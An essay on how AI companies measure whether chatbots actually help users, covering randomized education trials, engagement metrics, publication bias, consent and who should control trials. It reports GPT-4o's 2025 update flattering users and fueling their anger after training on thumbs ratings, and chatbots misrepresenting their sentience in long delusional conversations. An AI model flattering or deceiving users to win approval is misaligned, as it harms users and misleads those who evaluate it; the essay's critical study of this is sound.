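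According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, with good results on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the user results and released the update to everyone by April 25. It started to withdraw the update three days later and called the release "the wrong call".

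The A/B test correctly measured what people liked, but OpenAI had also just begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter, and it will score better on a test that uses the same ratings. To catch the problem, OpenAI needed a measure that it hadn't trained the model on. It has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behavior even when the A/B results are good.

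Measuring whether people return over several days is better than counting thumbs ratings, but it has a similar weakness, because people may also return to a chatbot that simply agrees with them more. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a live test of a new way to choose a chatbot's replies. The share of users who came back within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, while the time they spent chatting didn't change. In simulations, the method mainly made users more appreciative and less likely to disagree with the chatbot. The return rate may have risen because users were getting better answers or because the chatbot had become more agreeable.

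Long conversations can be a warning sign. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to run longer after a chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, so the messages may not have caused the longer conversations. But a company that selected models for longer conversations could easily select for such behavior too.

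Return visits are some evidence of benefit, especially when people use a tool for work and could easily switch to another. But some harms are invisible while people still have the tool. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people in which about ten minutes of AI help improved people's work while they had it. Once they lost it, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. In an ordinary A/B test nobody loses the chatbot, so the company would see only the improvement. One version can also win the test even if both leave people worse off than having no chatbot.

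### OpenAI's trials

OpenAI has also run trials that measured outcomes closer to users' interests. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. The control group studied with ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI overviews turned off. Two other groups had sessions of about 40 minutes in which they could use different versions of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students through a problem and checks their understanding.

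In microeconomics, students offered study mode scored about 15% higher, equivalent to an average mark rising from 60 to 69. In neuroscience, they did slightly better than the control group, but the difference could have been due to chance. OpenAI notes that technical problems cut into some students' study time. That may well explain the neuroscience result, but people look harder for explanations when a result disappoints them. If study mode had no effect and the two exams were independent, there would still be about a 10% chance of a significant difference on at least one of them. OpenAI did publish both results, and it reported the effect on all students offered study mode, not just those who used it most.

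A trial with Bocconi University in Milan had more participants but a less informative outcome. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) asked 1,053 first-year students to write up to 180 words on how the university's shop could attract more alumni. Some could use ChatGPT, some first had brief training in causal reasoning, some had both, and some had neither. ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from 2.09 in the control group. The training made students' ideas more varied but didn't improve their grades.

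The students still had ChatGPT while they wrote, so the trial measured how well they wrote with the tool. Asirvatham and colleagues state that they can't tell whether students learned anything or merely obtained better text. They also randomized whole classes, 13 in all, so each group had only three or four. One or two unusually good classes are unlikely to explain an effect as large as 0.86 points, but the smaller differences are much less certain.

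OpenAI's summary of the trial, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), is more upbeat. It says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT", although the experiment didn't trace how they arrived at their answers. It does warn that polished work gives a teacher less evidence of what a student understands, but leaves out the researchers' statement that they could not say whether students had learned anything.

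OpenAI thinks exams and essays miss too much, and is building the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite. Its software picks out moments in a student's chats when she might be learning, grades them, and tracks changes in, for example, whether she persists with hard problems. The suite also includes other organizations' standard tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory, and exam scores where schools supply them. With the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, OpenAI is studying the suite with nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 in Estonia over several months.

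A commentator in Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* found it suspicious that a company with mixed results would invent its own measure. The suspicion is fair for the parts based on chats, because OpenAI's software would be grading conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, and a student who appears more persistent may only be using ChatGPT more. It is less fair for the outside tests, and OpenAI is right that a single exam can't show whether learning lasts. One way to settle this is to check whether the chat-based scores predict how well students do months later without AI. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* pointed out at the launch that there were no published long-term results. OpenAI's later newsletter, *A consequential moment for AI and education*, describes research on AI and learning as "early and mixed".

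### Google's series of trials

The Sierra Leone trial is part of a series. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google announced further preregistered trials in other countries and a public playbook for people who want to run their own. Google and Fab AI also promise a brief report as each trial proceeds, and hope to combine the evidence across countries. If Google keeps this promise, it will be very useful, because anyone could then compare the registered trials with the published ones and ask about any that are missing.

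Ghahramani's announcement is another company summary that claims more than the trial showed. It states that "the majority of students benefited", which a comparison of averages can't show.

*Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google began offering Guided Learning in Google Classroom to schools around the world in November 2026, five months after the announcement. One positive trial in 12 schools is weak evidence for a tool offered that widely, but a global launch is a good opportunity to collect more. A company that can't reach every school on the same day can randomly choose which schools get the tool first, then compare their exam results with those of the schools still waiting. This costs little, and no school waits longer than it would have anyway.

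### Anthropic's usage data

Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments* describes free or discounted access to Claude for partners in health, education and employment, and the company's promise to share what it learns. It reports no trial results. In the spring of 2026, however, Anthropic took the unusual step of letting three outside research groups design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers never saw the conversations. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers received the resulting percentages.

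Such data can show where trials are most needed. Stanford researchers found that more than half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo, more than earlier research had suggested. But the data have no control group. For example, Oxford researchers found that people seemed more positive when Claude was warm, though cheerful people may simply get warmer replies. The records also end with the chat, so they can't show whether a user's legal letter worked or whether she could write the next one herself.

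METR, the third group, is trying to make up for the lack of a control group. It uses Claude to estimate how long each programming task would have taken without AI, and compares this with the time it took. Claude's estimates correlate with the times that developers needed in an earlier study, which is encouraging but not enough. Suppose three tasks take a programmer 1, 2 and 4 hours, with or without AI. If Claude estimates 2, 4 and 8 hours without AI, the correlation is perfect, but METR would conclude that AI had doubled her speed when it had saved her no time.

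A constant error like this would cancel out in a comparison of newer and older models, which has been METR's main interest so far. But people may bring different tasks to a newer model, and Claude may misjudge those tasks by a different amount. A small trial in which developers did some tasks without AI would help calibrate the guesses, if METR could find developers willing to take part.

### What companies can do that outsiders can't

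One reason for AI companies to run these trials is that only the developer can give a random half of its users a less flattering version of the same chatbot, keep that version unchanged for a year, and link people's later answers to how they used it. Outside researchers mostly have to study whichever product is on sale.

Companies also have the numbers. An effect of 0.02 SD on loneliness would be invisible in most trials, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a trial needs about

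$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.02^2} \approx 39{,}200$$

people in each group, or 78,400 in total. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even if only one person in ten agreed to take part and answered the questions, OpenAI would have had to invite fewer than 0.2% of them.

A company that tells schools its tutor helps pupils learn has a duty to find out whether that is true, because it profits from the product and decides how the product behaves. It is also in the best position to act on the results. An outside researcher who finds that a chatbot gives away solutions too readily can publish a paper and hope the developer responds, while the developer can change the instructions that afternoon and test the new version.

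These are good reasons for companies to provide the product, the lottery and the money, but they aren't reasons for companies to analyze the results or decide what gets published.

### Conflicts of interest

A company that earns more when its product looks good may publish only the trials that went well, and this can badly distort the evidence even if every published number is correct. Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.05 SD, and its developer runs a hundred trials with 400 pupils each. The standard error in each trial is about 0.10 SD, so a gain must reach about 0.20 SD to be statistically significant. About seven of the trials will show such a gain. If the company publishes only those, readers will see an average gain of about 0.24 SD, nearly five times the true effect.

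University researchers have published unfavorable results as well as favorable ones. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues at the University of Maryland) reports a trial with 2,379 students. In sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. The estimate for all courses was a loss of 0.29 SD, significant only at the 10% level, and students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD (interval 0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised exams with pen and paper. A vendor that had both results would be tempted to publish only the favorable one.

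Registering a trial in advance makes it harder to hide. The first entry for the Sierra Leone trial, AEA RCT Registry's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (2025), dates from September 18, 2025, four days before the listed start. But a company can still emphasize the most flattering of several planned estimates. Readers can correct for that if they can analyze the data themselves, as an outside writer did with METR's productivity experiment. For the Sierra Leone trial, the registry lists no public data, no restricted data available on request and no program files.

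Outside involvement doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest. Of the twelve people who wrote the Bocconi paper, two worked at OpenAI, one had worked there during the study and one was a paid contractor. The team disclosed these ties, registered the study and had ethics approval. I would not dismiss the results because of these ties.

The same problem affects people who review the evidence. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies that can support causal claims about AI in schools, up from 20 in March. The initiative is also OpenAI's partner on the measurement suite. Nothing suggests that this partnership has biased the review, but schools will find it increasingly hard to get advice from experts who have no ties to the companies.

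### Consent

In a notorious experiment in January 2012, Facebook spent a week showing one group of users fewer of their friends' cheerful posts and another group fewer of the gloomy ones. The experiment covered almost 690,000 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used slightly fewer positive words themselves, a drop of about one word in a thousand. Many users were furious that nobody had asked their permission. The researchers had treated agreement to Facebook's terms of use as consent.

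Facebook's software already decided every day which posts people saw. Facebook could have made everyone's feed gloomier without running an experiment, but many people object more to the experiment. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, which covers 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital wants doctors to follow safety steps and can print them on badges or on posters. People tended to find either choice acceptable, but often thought it wrong to assign patients at random to one or the other to learn which worked better.

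If companies respond to such reactions by releasing changes untested, or by testing them without telling anyone, users are less protected. OpenAI also had nobody's consent when it released its flattering update to everyone. But people's objections to experiments are sometimes reasonable. In *Critical Condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn found that people dislike a company's experiment no more than they dislike the worst treatment in it. If that is right, Facebook's mistake was to make some people's feeds gloomier on purpose, and a trial comparing two versions that users find acceptable should offend people much less.

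Trials that measure benefit also need information that ordinary A/B tests don't collect, such as exam results or how lonely someone feels. A company should ask users for permission before collecting this, even if both versions of the product are harmless. As with schools that volunteer, the results may then apply only to the people who agree.

People can consent to a trial and still be misled during it. In the Eedi trial, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), all 165 students and every tutor gave informed consent. Yet the platform told students that their tutor was human even when it was an AI. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to hide who is in which group, but they can tell people beforehand that they may be talking to an AI and tell them afterward whether they were.

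### Withholding the tool and waiting for results

Withholding an AI tutor from a control group is hard to justify when there is already strong evidence that the tutor works, but then there is also less need for a trial. When nobody knows whether it works, the control group may end up better off, as it did in Maryland. A district with licenses for half of its classrooms has to leave some pupils out anyway, and a lottery is at least as fair as giving the licenses to the most enthusiastic principals. The control group can get the tool when the trial ends. For medical or mental-health uses, an independent committee should also review interim results and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

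Long-term effects are harder to measure, because the control group has to go without the tool for a long time. Few people would accept a year without any chatbot, but more would accept a year with a version that flatters less or makes pupils try a problem first. Comparing two versions would also be more useful to a developer deciding how its chatbot should behave.

The most practical objection to these trials is that they are slow. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, based on a trial of whether AI helps people with laboratory work, warns that long, rigorous studies don't fit commercial release schedules. It recommends a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, and says a shortage of skilled people, especially to run operations, is a bigger barrier than cost. A trial of benefit doesn't have to delay a release. A company can launch a new model while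 keeping a small random group of consenting users on the old one, or withhold a feature from them through several updates, then compare how the two groups are doing after a year.

Companies have already found ways to speed up their engagement tests. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta that predicts the result of a seven-day A/B test before any user sees the new model. The model answers 4,832 fixed prompts, and the system estimates from the answers whether users would return within six hours. On its own, this estimate predicted a significant change in the wrong direction in 31 of 113 comparisons. The full system, which calibrates the estimate against earlier A/B tests, made no such errors.

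Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not predict user welfare. But a developer could build a similar system to predict what pupils will remember a month later, and use it to check every update within hours. The developer would first need many trials that measured what pupils remembered, because without them nobody could tell whether the predictions were reliable or got the direction of an effect wrong. Slow trials are therefore worth running even if the model they test is obsolete by the time they finish.

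### Who should control what

Companies and researchers can divide the work in several ways:

| Arrangement | Design | Data | Publication | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company runs the trial | Company | Company | Company | OpenAI's study-mode trial |
| Company pays, outsiders measure the outcome | Company and partners | Company and partners | Company and partners | Google and Fab AI in Sierra Leone |
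| Independent researchers run it, company gives access | Researchers | Researchers, with usage records from the company | Researchers | Khanmigo in Tennessee |
| Regulator or buyer requires it | Company or researchers, to an official standard | Official body can demand it | Depends on the rules | Letrus in Brazil |

Company-run trials are the fastest, and they suit the many small decisions developers make about their products. OpenAI, for example, can test which of two versions of study mode teaches more without involving a university. But when a company uses a trial to persuade other people that its product works, those people have to trust the company at every step.

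Independent measurement reduces the need to trust the company. In Sierra Leone, an outside firm ran the tests, so nobody at Google could change the scores. But Google and Fab AI still controlled the analysis and the summary.

Independent researchers with access to the product are a better choice than the company to run trials that test public claims of benefit. In Tennessee, the researchers were free to conclude that the AI tutor might have contributed nothing, something a company would have been unlikely to volunteer. But the company can refuse access, or offer it only to researchers it expects to be friendly.

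A contract can protect researchers once they have started, though it can't force a company to cooperate. Anthropic's agreements for its data pilot let the company review findings only for users' privacy, information that would help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information and accuracy. The researchers could otherwise publish whatever they found. Similar but tighter terms would work for trials. "Accuracy" and "confidential information" can be interpreted broadly, so a company should have a few weeks to comment on a paper but no power to hold it back over a disagreement about accuracy.

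Regulators could make trials compulsory, as they do for new drugs. Drug companies usually pay for and run their own trials, but regulators decide what evidence is good enough and can examine the data. Germany has a lighter version for health apps. A developer that wants public insurers to pay for its app has to show in a comparative study that the app improves patients' health or care, but it can get provisional approval for a year while it collects the evidence. A regulator could demand a trial for a specific claim, such as that a tutor raises exam results, but it couldn't sensibly demand a new one for every update of a general chatbot.

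Governments that buy AI tools don't have to wait for such a law. *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* (Vota, 2026) describes a trial in Brazil in which economists chose at random which of 178 public schools got Letrus, an AI tool that gives pupils feedback on their essays. An education ministry can make a trial like this a condition of the contract and require the researchers to publish the result whether or not the ministry buys the tool.
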